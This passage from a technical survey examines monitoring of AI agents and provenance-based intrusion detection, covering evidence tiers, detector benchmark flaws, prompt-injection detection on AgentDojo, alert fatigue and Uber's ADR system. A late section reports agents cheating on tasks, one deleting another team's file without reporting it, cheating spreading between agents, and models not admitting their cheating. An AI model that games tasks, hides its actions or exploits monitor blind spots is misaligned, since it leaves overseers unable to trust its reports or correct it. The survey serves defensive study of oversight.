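Suppose two agents have the key and either would send it out if the other didn't. Removing one prevents nothing, but removing both prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If three agents work in sequence and the harm needs all three, removing any one prevents it, so ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A value near 1 shows the harm came from the combination. It doesn't show that anyone intended this, because a company that runs spare agents for reliability would have the same structure.

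The design then limits what investigators may claim to what their evidence supports:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one witness, with checks for changes and gaps | What the log recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with the suspected cause removed | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation was behind it |

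In the support ticket example, investigators with E1 evidence could say that the script opened the key file, and with E2 evidence they could say that the ticket led the agent to run the script. The matching credentials in the Hugging Face case wouldn't be enough for E3, which also requires replays. Investigators can't add missing evidence after an incident, so an operator has to decide beforehand which tiers it wants to be able to reach.

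HANSARD is a design with no measurements behind it. Replays may be impossible when a provider changes a hosted model without notice, and nobody has measured how much overhead five recorders and repeated replays would add to a busy system. The tiers are the most immediately useful part, because an investigator can apply the distinction between a recorded event and a proven cause to any log.

### The privacy cost of a fuller record

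Better evidence usually requires recording more of what people type and what agents read. At Uber, Li and colleagues found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had accidentally left the company's network. Storing these records in a central archive also lets an employer read its staff's conversations with their agents.

Besides the redaction, encryption and restricted access described earlier, Uber stores the records in systems it can audit. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. Uber's prompt scanner flagged 212 apparent credentials, of which 206 were real, but Li and colleagues don't report how many it missed.

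Recorders can also make a record verifiable without revealing all of its content. Halo-record stores a fingerprint and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments, but it redacts only secrets in common formats and could miss an unusual one. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

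Analysing the logs can spread the secrets in them further. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models run by outside providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines, so the credentials in the logs never left its systems.

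## What tests of graph-based detectors have shown

Even when the record is complete and nobody has tampered with it, a graph-based detector can succeed while relying little on the connections in the graph. Each node comes with text, such as a program's name, a file's path or a network address. If an intruder runs a program that the machine has never run before, a detector could catch it by its unfamiliar name alone.

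To show that the graph helps, researchers need a comparison in which only the graph changes. They can give one detector the text and the connections, and another only the text. They can also swap the real connections for false ones and see whether the detector gets worse. Neither comparison means much unless the detectors use the same data, labels and rules for setting thresholds, which they rarely did before 2025.

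### Labels that made detection look easy

Researchers had reported near-perfect accuracy for many of the detectors published before 2025, but companies were reluctant to use them. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, in *ORTHRUS* (2025), mainly blame poor quality of attribution, meaning that an analyst has to do a lot of work to investigate a detector's output, find the root cause of an attack, understand its consequences and dismiss false alarms. For example, an alert that identifies the script, the key file and the outside address has high quality of attribution, while one that covers everything a machine did in 15 minutes has low quality, even if it includes the attack.

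The published scores hid this problem because of how researchers labelled the attacks. The tests of ThreaTrace, FLASH and MAGIC counted every node within two steps of an attack node as malicious. The tests of KAIROS counted every node in the same batch of events, and those of another detector, R-CAID, counted everything that descended from the attack's source. Jiang and colleagues instead compared DARPA's written reports with the recordings by hand, and picked out the nodes that took part in each attack:

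| Recording | Nodes in the test data | Within two steps | Same batch | Descendants | Identified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS 2018 | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| THEIA 2018 | 699,295 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
| ClearScope 2018 | 111,394 | 32,451 | 8,727 | 2,750 | 41 |
| CADETS 2019 | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| THEIA 2019 | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |
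| ClearScope 2019 | 150,725 | 48,488 | 8,636 | 1,020 | 51 |

A detector that flagged exactly the 12,852 nodes within two steps of the CADETS 2018 attacks would have 100% precision and recall under the two-step rule. By the hand count, its precision would be about 0.5%, and an analyst would have to sort through almost 190 nodes for each one that was part of an attack.

Jiang and colleagues' detector, also named ORTHRUS, flags nodes whose events it predicts badly, as KAIROS does. It then traces the dependencies between flagged nodes to produce a short graph of the attack. On all six recordings, it flagged at least one node from every attack and raised fewer false alarms than the five earlier detectors in the comparison.

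### Thresholds, tuning and luck

In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a single framework and found nine shortcomings, several of which concern the tests more than the detectors.

One problem is that researchers use test data to make choices about their detectors. A researcher who sets a detector's threshold after seeing the test results can pick a value that separates the attack from everything else. A company using the detector can't do this because it doesn't know in advance which events will be attacks. Some detectors also learned their numerical representations of words from the test data, so those representations already included the names of the attackers' programs.

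ORTHRUS has a subtler version of this problem. It splits the nodes above its threshold into two groups and reports only the more abnormal group. This can remove false alarms when there is an attack, but when there isn't one, the reported nodes would all be harmless.

Researchers also tended to tune their own systems carefully and leave rival systems untuned. The same detector with the same settings can give very different results depending on the random numbers it starts from. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), a paper about the shared framework, points out that most studies still report a single run. It also cites an audit in which Abrar and colleagues found that missing code, data or important details made many published results impossible to reproduce.

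### Velox

Bilot and colleagues also tested how much of the detectors' complexity was necessary. In experiments that took more than 453 days of computing time, they combined and removed parts of the eight systems. The result was Velox, which examines one event at a time. It converts the text of the event's two nodes into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to predict the event's type. Like KAIROS, Velox treats a badly predicted event as suspicious, but it keeps no history for the nodes and ignores their neighbours. If an unfamiliar program reads a password file, Velox can flag the event based on the two names, but has no information about where the program came from or what it does next.

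Velox matched or beat the more complex systems on five of seven DARPA datasets, and it was faster and used less memory. The main measure was attack detection precision, which combines how many attacks a detector finds with how reliable its alerts are. A detector needs only one correct alert per attack for full credit. CADETS 2018 contains three attacks, so a detector that flagged one node from each and nothing harmless would get a perfect score of 1 despite missing 65 of the 68 malicious nodes.

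In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) write that they hadn't expected text alone to work so well. They question whether the DARPA recordings are realistic, citing work by Liu and colleagues which found that the harmless activity was synthetic and the attacks too conspicuous. So Velox may have done well because unfamiliar names really are enough to catch most intruders, or because the staged attacks used names that were too easy to spot. Further tests on the same recordings can't settle which explanation is right.

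### An allowlist against four learned detectors

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under stricter rules. Their main test used only recordings with reproducible process labels, a public audit of defects, and attacks on enough different days to keep the test period separate. Four recordings from DARPA's 2018 exercise qualified: CADETS, FiveDirections, TRACE and THEIA. The 2019 recordings did not qualify because Guerra and colleagues knew of no public audit of the labels.

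The labels came from REAPr, an existing collection that counts a process as part of an attack if it lies on both a forward trace from the attack's starting point and a backward trace from its final effects. Guerra and colleagues left a process out of the scoring if only the forward trace reached it, because DARPA's reports are too vague to establish whether it belonged to the attack. They also excluded known recording errors.

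The evaluation reserved the last days of each recording for the final test. The threshold for each learned detector was the highest score that detector gave to any harmless process in a separate validation period. Each learned detector's results are averages over five runs.

The learned detectors were Velox, ORTHRUS without its grouping step, MAGIC, and a new one named Theseus. Theseus builds a graph for every 15 minutes of activity and combines each node's text with that of its immediate neighbours. It learns to reconstruct this combination for normal activity and gives a high score to any process it reconstructs badly.

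Guerra and colleagues compared these with an allowlist, which is simply a list of the program names and paths that appeared during training. It flags any process whose program is not on the list. It learns nothing about behaviour, and an intruder who used only programs already on the machine would escape it. Nevertheless, the allowlist had the best F1 score on all four recordings:

| Recording | Attack processes in the test | Allowlist | Velox | ORTHRUS | MAGIC | Theseus |
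|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | about 1,400 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 26 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TRACE | 49 | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| THEIA | 67 | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

(The numbers of attack processes follow from the allowlist's published precision and recall.)

Most of these scores are very poor, including the allowlist's. On FiveDirections, the allowlist flagged 322 processes, and only one was part of the attack. On TRACE, it caught 40 of the 49 attack processes but also flagged 660 harmless ones. These results don't justify relying on an allowlist. But if a list of names can beat a graph-based detector on a recording, a good F1 score on that recording is not evidence that the graph helped.

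The ranking also depends on how Guerra and colleagues set the thresholds. One unusual but harmless process in the validation period can raise a learned detector's threshold so much that it misses almost everything. When they lowered Velox's threshold on TRACE to 30% of its original value, its F1 rose to 0.162, above the allowlist's 0.107, but its false positive rate rose to 0.26%, several times the allowlist's.

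### One alert or the whole attack

On CADETS, Velox had a precision of 0.883, so most of what it flagged belonged to an attack, but its F1 was only 0.007. Together, these figures imply a recall of about 0.35%, or roughly five of the 1,400 attack processes.

This is a good result for someone watching for break-ins, because five alerts that are nearly all correct are enough to start an investigation. Someone who has to repair the machine would find it poor, since they must still find almost 1,400 attack processes by other means. Velox scored 0.870 on attack detection precision, which measures success at detecting break-ins.

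Differences in labeling explain part of the contrast with earlier results. Jiang and colleagues identified 68 malicious nodes of all kinds in the 2018 CADETS recording, while the REAPr labels imply about 1,400 malicious processes in the test period alone. Five correct detections would be about 7% of 68 but only 0.4% of 1,400. The two sets of labels differ in what they count as part of an attack, and neither is obviously wrong.

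ORTHRUS's precision on CADETS varied widely between runs, with a mean of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.548. Three runs with perfect precision and two with zero would produce these figures. Reporting only one such run could have made the detector look either flawless or useless.

When attacks are rare, some summary scores can also be high even if a detector performs poorly. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack process gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. MAGIC had an AUROC of 0.997 on TRACE, but the test contained about 2.5 million harmless processes, so on average about 7,500 of them scored higher than an attack process. Average precision, which depends on how many of the highest-scoring processes are malicious, was only 0.006.

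### Where richer data helped

The exception was THEIA, where Theseus had an average precision of 0.551 and the next best detector, MAGIC, had 0.088. Theseus's F1 of 0.251 was just below the allowlist's. When Guerra and colleagues lowered its threshold to 60% of the original value, its F1 rose to 0.623, and its false positive rate was about an eighth of the allowlist's. This shows how well Theseus ranked the processes, but a company might not have achieved the same result, because it couldn't have known that 60% was a good choice without the test results.

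Guerra and colleagues think THEIA's text is part of the explanation. They measured the usable text in each recording as:

Q = C × H

Q is the product of C, the share of text fields that are filled in, and H, the entropy, which measures how varied the words are. Q is 6.72 for THEIA (0.870 × 7.72) and 1.74 for CADETS (0.240 × 7.25). CADETS contains nearly 225,000 processes but only 130 different command strings, so a model has little to learn from them. FiveDirections has a varied vocabulary but includes a command line for only 3.1% of its processes.

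The recordings have other defects that could mislead a detector. FiveDirections has gaps of up to 8.5 days. In THEIA, the settings of the program that generated harmless activity changed partway through, so a detector could mistake the change for an attack. Guerra and colleagues therefore used only the last, stable part. In TRACE, 59% of the events referred to something other than a process, file or network connection, and the researchers' graph did not include them.

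The results on THEIA are the best evidence in this comparison that a richer model can help, but they are weaker evidence that the graph itself helps. ORTHRUS also learns from neighbouring nodes, yet its average precision on THEIA was 0.003, below Velox's 0.028. Giving Theseus explicit counts of each node's connections lowered its average precision from 0.551 to 0.312. Theseus's F1 also varied widely between runs. THEIA differs from the other recordings in its attacks and background activity as well as its text, so Guerra and colleagues can't isolate the cause.

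Another test used ATLASv2, a set of Windows recordings with a different format. The allowlist again had the best F1 on both machines, though Theseus did better than Velox.

These findings also affect how to interpret the mimicry tests described earlier, several of which used CADETS 2018. If detectors can find the attacks in that recording mostly from names, it is poorly suited to testing whether connections make a detector harder to fool.

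### AScope with and without its graph

The most direct test of a security graph for agents comes from AScope, which joins agents' messages to operating-system events. Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios involving groups of agents in five applications, recorded the messages and the events, and marked 72 malicious nodes and 23 attack paths by hand.

AScope found 55 of the 72 nodes, with two false alarms, for an F1 of 85.3%. It did less well on complete paths, recovering 13 of the 23 and reporting three wrong ones, for an F1 of 66.7%. It missed some paths because several met at the same node and it merged them into one.

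Cai and colleagues then gave the same language model the same policies and the raw logs, without the graph. F1 for nodes fell to 21.9%. Removing the step that picks out sensitive items lowered F1 only to 62.0%, and removing the final analysis of paths lowered it to 78.3%. Building the graph was also the fastest step, taking about 16 milliseconds per scenario, while the whole analysis took between 52 seconds and more than three minutes, depending on the model.

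The drop from 85.3% to 21.9% without the graph is large enough to take seriously, even with ten scenarios. But the model read only a few high-scoring paths when it had the graph and had to find the attack in the full log when it didn't, so some of the benefit may come from having less to read. A fairer comparison would give the model the same selected events as a plain list.

The second test used 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, which has no operating-system events. In 288 of the runs, a prompt injection achieved its goal, and in the other 357 it failed. Cai and colleagues compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, part of a security toolkit named LlamaFirewall, which checks whether an agent's reasoning still fits the user's goal. Both used the same model and saw the same evidence:

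| Measure | AScope | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 284 of 288 (98.6%) | 284 of 288 (98.6%) |
| Other runs flagged | 81 of 357 (22.7%) | 35 of 357 (9.8%) |
| Precision | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| F1 | 87.0% | 93.6% |

The two detectors disagreed on 46 runs, and all 46 were false alarms by AScope. Among the runs that used Slack, AScope flagged 18 of the 29 in which the attack failed.

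Every run contained a planted instruction, so these false alarms came from runs in which an attempted hijacking failed. A security team might well want to hear about such attempts, which makes the false alarms less serious than they look. The 22.7% also does not estimate how often AScope would interrupt ordinary work. However, without system events, AScope's more elaborate analysis was no better than a simpler check at finding successful attacks, and it was worse at recognising failed ones.

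Cai and colleagues suggest that system events would help AScope tell the two apart. This is plausible, since a log could show whether the agent really sent the file. But the tests can't confirm it, because they used different scenarios, and one scored nodes and paths while the other scored whole runs. Researchers would need to score the same runs with and without system events to measure what the events add.

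Small tests by a detector's own designers can show that a method can work on the attacks they had in mind, and they are useful for comparing versions of it. They are much less useful for predicting how it will perform in use. All ten cross-layer scenarios contained an attack, so they don't measure how many alerts AScope would raise in a week of normal work. NeuroTaint's scores have a similar weakness because its designers wrote the 400 scenarios themselves.

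### Detecting ordinary errors

Larger tests exist for a related problem, finding mistakes in agents' work. In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents solve puzzles modelled on an escape room. The agents had to choose which puzzle to try first, read clues, do calculations and call tools. Software generated the puzzles with known answers, so it could label every step as right or wrong. This produced 5,200 labelled runs from five language models.

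Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on a subset with 17,180 steps, of which about 20% were wrong. The results depended heavily on what a detector had to learn from:

| Available for training | Notable results (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma language models: 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Only correct steps | DOMINANT (graph-based): 0.70; TAM (graph-based): 0.42 |
| 5% of the wrong steps labelled | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard (graph-based): 0.80 each |
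| All steps labelled | XGBoost: 0.88; random forest: 0.86; G-Safeguard: 0.83 |

XGBoost and random forest are standard methods that work on a table of features, such as message length and a numerical summary of the message's meaning. With full labels, they beat G-Safeguard, which models the messages between agents as a graph. Another test made only correct steps available, which is closer to the situation of a company that has never recorded an attack. One graph-based method did best in that test, but another did worse than guessing.

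The hardest errors to detect were poor choices of which puzzle to try next, for which the detectors' average AUROC was 0.51. When one error led to others, detectors caught the first error slightly less often than similar errors elsewhere, and caught errors in the middle of the chain more often, by up to 12 percentage points. This is discouraging for investigators, who usually need to find the first error.

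None of these errors was an attack, and the agents weren't trying to hide anything. A fifth of the steps were wrong, whereas real attacks are much rarer. MAADBench is therefore better evidence about how to design a detector than about whether the detector would catch a hijacked agent.

### Rewiring the connections

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent's graph contains useful information. It used six collections of coding, web-browsing and customer-service runs to test predictions of whether a run would fail. The baseline ignored dependencies and used only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. These counts already carry some information about failure, because long runs fail at different rates from short ones.

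Zhao then added four summaries of which steps relied on which earlier ones, such as the length of the longest chain. These raised AUROC by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 on three of the six collections but did not raise it on the other three. Some of these gains disappeared when Zhao changed the prediction method or made sure that the same task never appeared in both training and test data.

Zhao tested whether the true connections between steps improve predictions by comparing the real graph with altered ones. The altered graphs kept the number of earlier steps that each step relied on, but changed which steps these were. The average difference in AUROC was −0.0003, and the difference was not statistically reliable on any of the six collections. On one set of coding runs, a chain that only linked each step to the one before scored 0.827, compared with 0.804 for the real graph.

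Dependency explosion makes this problem worse. If an investigator assumes that every step relied on all earlier ones, two runs of the same length get identical graphs, whatever the agents did. Such a graph shows only the length of the run, but a detector that uses it can still look successful if length happens to predict failure.

Zhao tested three standard graph neural networks. Within a single collection, they did about as well as the simple counts and summaries. When Zhao trained them on some collections and tested them on another, they did worse, and the simple summaries held up better. With one prediction method, the summaries stayed above chance on all six unseen collections, while the counts alone fell below chance on two. This advantage was less consistent with other methods.

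Zhao limits the negative result to these data and features. Two of the four summaries can't change when the connections are rewired this way, so the test could have missed a real effect. Predicting failure also differs from detecting a theft, where the only evidence may be a particular connection, such as the one from a key file to an outside address.

The same control would be useful for testing a security monitor. Cai and colleagues removed AScope's graph but did not rewire it. Keeping the same events but giving the supervisor false paths between them could show whether it needs the true path from the ticket to the key or only a short list of suspicious events.

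## Alert fatigue: more warnings than people can check

A monitor that detects an attack does little good if nobody acts on its warning. Rao defines alert fatigue as analysts receiving so many alerts that they can't respond to them all. In 2013, intruders stole 40 million card records from the US retailer Target. According to *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), the company's software had raised numerous alerts, but the security team took them for false alarms because similar alerts were so common. *NODOZE* also cites a study by the security company FireEye, in which most organisations received 17,000 alerts a week and properly investigated only 4% of them.

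False alarms are one cause of alert fatigue, and more than half of the alerts in the FireEye study were false. But even a perfectly accurate detector could overwhelm its users. Some true alarms are minor, such as when an agent breaks a rule but does no damage. Others take too much work to investigate, for example when the alert comes with a graph of several thousand nodes (the poor quality of attribution discussed earlier). A more accurate detector reduces only the false alarms. Users also need some way to rank or fix minor alarms in bulk, and shorter explanations for alarms that take too much work to investigate.

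### The base-rate problem

As the earlier scoring example showed, most warnings can be false when harm is rare. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, applied this statistical point to intrusion detection in 1999. Suppose that a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 1%:

true alerts = 10 × 0.67 ≈ 7
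false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
precision = 6.7 / (6.7 + 99.9) ≈ 6%

Rao gives 15 minutes as an example of the time an analyst has for each alert. At that pace, checking the day's 107 alerts would take about 27 hours, more than three people can do in a working day, and would find seven harmful sessions.

Better recall barely improves precision, which would rise only to 9% if the monitor found all ten harmful sessions. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one false alert per 1,500 harmless sessions.

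The problem gets worse when a detector judges smaller units. Rao suggests perhaps one event in a million is malicious. At that rate, a detector that judged each event separately with a 1% false positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms for every malicious event.

### NoDoze

NoDoze, built by Hassan and colleagues, ranks an existing detector's alerts by how rare their causal history is. In one staged attack, a receptionist downloads ransomware that looks like a PDF reader, and the malware connects to other company machines. The receptionist's computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic tool on it, which also connects to another machine. The detector raises an alert for each connection, and the two alerts look almost the same.

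Their histories are very different. The malware came from an unusual website and made the machine's print service start a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened in that company before. The technician's tool came from an internal software store and ran commands that the company's staff used regularly.

To measure this, NoDoze keeps a database of how often each event has occurred across the company. The probability of a step is roughly:

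p = (times this source did this to this target) / (times this source did this to any target)

Suppose 5 of a browser's 5,000 contacts with outside addresses were with one particular address. The probability of that step is 0.001. NoDoze counts an event at most once per machine per day, so a program can't make an action look common by repeating it. NoDoze then combines the steps before and after the alert into a single score, and a chain of rare steps ranks highest.

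Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on five days of activity from 191 machines at NEC Labs America. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 314 were false and 50 came from attacks the researchers had staged. With the threshold set low enough to keep all 50 true alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. That would leave an analyst about 100 alerts to read, half of them true.

The researchers estimate that this saves about 90 hours of work, assuming each false alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate. They didn't time any analysts, and they cite studies in which an investigation took between 10 and 40 minutes, so the saving could be from 44 to 176 hours. The 84% is also a best case, because it depends on a threshold that fits the 50 known attacks, and a company could not choose that threshold in advance.

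NoDoze also makes each alert easier to investigate. It cut the graph of the ransomware attack from 5,948 nodes to 19, and the graphs of nine other attacks by similar proportions. But building and ranking the graphs takes up to 200 seconds for 95% of the alerts. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) object in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based methods can take over a minute per alert, while customers of security products may face tens of millions of alerts a day. At one minute each, processing 10 million alerts a day would require about 7,000 machines running continuously.

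More context can improve the ranking of alerts, but it doesn't always. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two of the DARPA recordings, CADETS and THEIA. A ranking method that used the causal history around each alert put more of the true cases in the top five than simpler methods did, by up to 29 percentage points on CADETS and 75 on THEIA. Adding predictions of the next 40 minutes moved the true cases on THEIA from an average position of 22 to 8.5, but the benefit varied with how far ahead the predictions extended.

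### Cost and workload in companies

For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten security managers at companies that use or sell detection software, most of them Chinese. All ten considered provenance-based detectors more effective than conventional ones, mainly because the graphs made alerts easier to interpret. Seven complained of too many false alarms, and all ten complained of the load on the monitored machines.

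Most of the managers named operating cost, including the labour of checking alerts, as the main barrier to adoption. Collecting the data can make a program take up to nine times as long to run. Some detectors need over 200 megabytes of server memory for each machine, while the companies expected about 20. Dong and colleagues add that researchers tend to reduce one kind of labour but increase another. Some systems raise few alerts but attach huge graphs to them, while others produce short graphs and many false alarms.

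The managers' teams were already used to false alarms, so they may have had low expectations. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the alarms directly by testing five detectors on data from customers of two security services, which together cover about 5,000 Windows machines and 10,000 Linux servers.

One of the Windows machines ran unfamiliar programs every day. After training on one day of data, MAGIC, FLASH and NodLink had false positive rates above 23% over the following week, while KAIROS stayed below 12% and ORTHRUS below 1%. Many of the false alarms came from ordinary activity. For example, one Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and the user once downloaded a large number of images during an online meeting.

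Detectors that raised fewer false alarms weren't necessarily better. On a server that intruders had taken over to mine cryptocurrency, NodLink found 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. Checking that machine's false alarms from one day, at 15 minutes each, would take an analyst about five years of full-time work. ORTHRUS flagged nine malicious nodes and nine harmless ones, which is enough to start an investigation. But in another real attack, where the intruder had been stealing data since before the monitoring began, ORTHRUS raised 16 false alarms and missed the attack.

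Many of NodLink's alerts were repeats. In one run, it flagged 27,329 malicious nodes from 112 distinct programs or other entities, and 39,817 harmless nodes from 321. Grouping the alerts by entity would leave 433 items to check instead of about 67,000.

Xiao and colleagues also tried grouping processes that behave alike and dismissing the most frequent kinds. On the Windows machine, this lowered NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checked one process from each group could avoid two thirds of the work. However, an attack may also repeat itself, as the mining software did, and the method could then dismiss it as frequent behaviour.

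### ADR's two stages

The best evidence on alert fatigue for AI agents comes from ADR, Uber's monitoring system, whose sensor collects sessions from employees' laptops. Li and colleagues modelled its detector on how security teams divide their work. In the first stage, triage, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) quickly reads every session and passes on anything doubtful. In the second, another model (Claude Sonnet 4) investigates the sessions passed on. It can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known kinds of attack and check company policies.

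To test ADR, Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a collection of 302 tasks with an average of 28.5 tool calls each. Of these, 42 contain an attack or a policy violation and 260 are harmless. They compared ADR with three existing detectors:

| Detector | Harmful tasks found (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ADR without triage | about 34 | 2 | $0.031 |
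| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

Access to source code explains part of ADR's lead. Without that access, ADR's recall fell from 67% to 57% and its precision from 100% to about 83%. ADR was weakest on abuse of permissions, where it found one case in five. That sample is tiny, but an agent acting on its own aims would be likely to misuse legitimate access in this way.

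The second row shows that triage saves time but misses some harmful tasks. Li and colleagues told the first model to pass a session to the second model when in doubt, yet it discarded about six harmful tasks that the second would have caught. The first model settled 41% of the tasks by itself and reduced the average time per task from 28 to 18.5 seconds.

At 10,000 sessions a day, the saving in model fees would be only about $70 a day, but reducing the time people spend on false alerts could matter far more. Two false alarms in 260 tasks is a rate of 0.8%, which would mean about 77 false alerts a day, taking up 19 hours of an analyst's time. However, a difference between zero and two false alarms could easily be chance, so the benchmark doesn't show that triage prevents them.

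Finding no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks also doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 7%, and analysts would receive the 100 false alerts a day from the earlier calculation. On AgentDojo, ADR found all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of the 55 harmless tasks, a rate of 5.5%. At that rate, Uber's analysts would receive about 545 false alerts a day.

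### ADR in daily use

ADR had run at Uber for over ten months when Li and colleagues published their results, and was processing more than 10,000 sessions a day from over 7,200 machines. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true and 49% as false. The other 17% were true but not malicious, and came mostly from security staff testing Uber's defences.

A precision of 34% is far below the benchmark's 100%, but it is respectable for such rare events. If ten sessions a day were harmful and ADR found 67% of them, these proportions would imply a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Readers can't check this estimate because Li and colleagues report neither the total number of alerts nor an estimate of how many harmful sessions ADR missed.

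Most of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large body of code. Li and colleagues argue that many of these alarms were cautious referrals of difficult cases and shouldn't count as errors, as they do in a benchmark. That describes the detector's behaviour fairly, but an analyst still has to read each flagged session.

The most common true alerts were about passwords and keys that had left the company. Staff soon received more of these alerts than they could review by hand, so true alerts alone were enough to overload them.

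This overload was another reason Uber used the hook described earlier to block such leaks in advance. The hook uses no language model and looks for text that matches the format of a known type of credential or seems unusually random. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it made 206 correct detections and 6 false ones, a precision of 97%.

Blocking also changes who has to deal with a mistake. A wrong block interrupts one employee, who can see what happened, while a wrong alert goes into a queue for someone who must first reconstruct the session. But the scanner works because credentials tend to have recognisable formats. Unauthorised payments and deleted files don't, and Li and colleagues found that simple checks fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does or what the company allows.

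### Misbehaviour may not be rare

The base-rate problem depends on harmful sessions being rare. That is a reasonable assumption for intrusions, but agents may misbehave in minor ways much more often. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

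At these rates, between 80 and 6,280 of every 10,000 daily sessions would involve cheating. But the rates come from tests and can't be assumed to hold in deployment. Gray Swan's result is an average over 25 scenarios built to study cheating, and many everyday sessions may offer no shortcut worth taking. The average also gives each scenario the same weight, however rarely it comes up at work.

An agent's surroundings can also raise or lower the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the share that cheated reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested its agents one at a time could badly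 underestimate how often they would cheat in a group.

Reports from ordinary use suggest that most misbehaviour does little damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about agents. A language model rated 79% of its 3,607 incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the collection can't show how common misbehaviour is. The true share of minor cases may be higher, because people probably don't post about most small annoyances.

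Frequent minor misbehaviour would increase both the precision in the earlier calculation and the analysts' workload. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, which is serious in 10 of them, and that the monitor still has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would raise about 335 true alerts and 95 false ones, so precision would rise from 6% to 78%. But the analysts would have four times as many alerts to read, and still only about seven would be serious.

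Vaid found that minor cheating can spread through a group of agents, so showing people only the serious alerts may be risky. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection if other agents could still see it, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. A monitor might therefore need to remove the cheat from the agents' shared record, even when no person needs to read the alert.

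Alerts about agents can be easier to reduce than alerts about human intruders. Many agent sessions run on the same model with the same instructions, so hundreds of minor alerts may have a single cause. For example, if an agent keeps deleting shared files, narrowing its permissions once could prevent the whole series. When alerts share a cause, grouping them would save more work than ranking them one by one.

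### Language models as first reviewers

ADR uses models to read every session, which people could not do. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 sessions a day would take 2,500 hours to review. At the benchmark's price, ADR's second model could investigate all of them for about $310 a day. Models can also review the last session as carefully as the first, and their findings let a person start from an explanation instead of a raw log.

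The agent itself would be the easiest reviewer to use, but its answers are unreliable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their behaviour after tests in which they had tried to cheat. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9% to 14% for four of these models, over 475 runs each.

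A separate reviewer has less reason to protect the agent, but it may share the agent's blind spots. If two models each miss 20% of harmful sessions, both miss 4% when their mistakes are independent and 20% when their mistakes are the same. Models from different developers might differ more, but many developers train on similar text and similar examples of good behaviour. How much the blind spots of agents and reviewers overlap in practice is an open question, and the answer strongly affects how far a company can rely on a separate reviewer.

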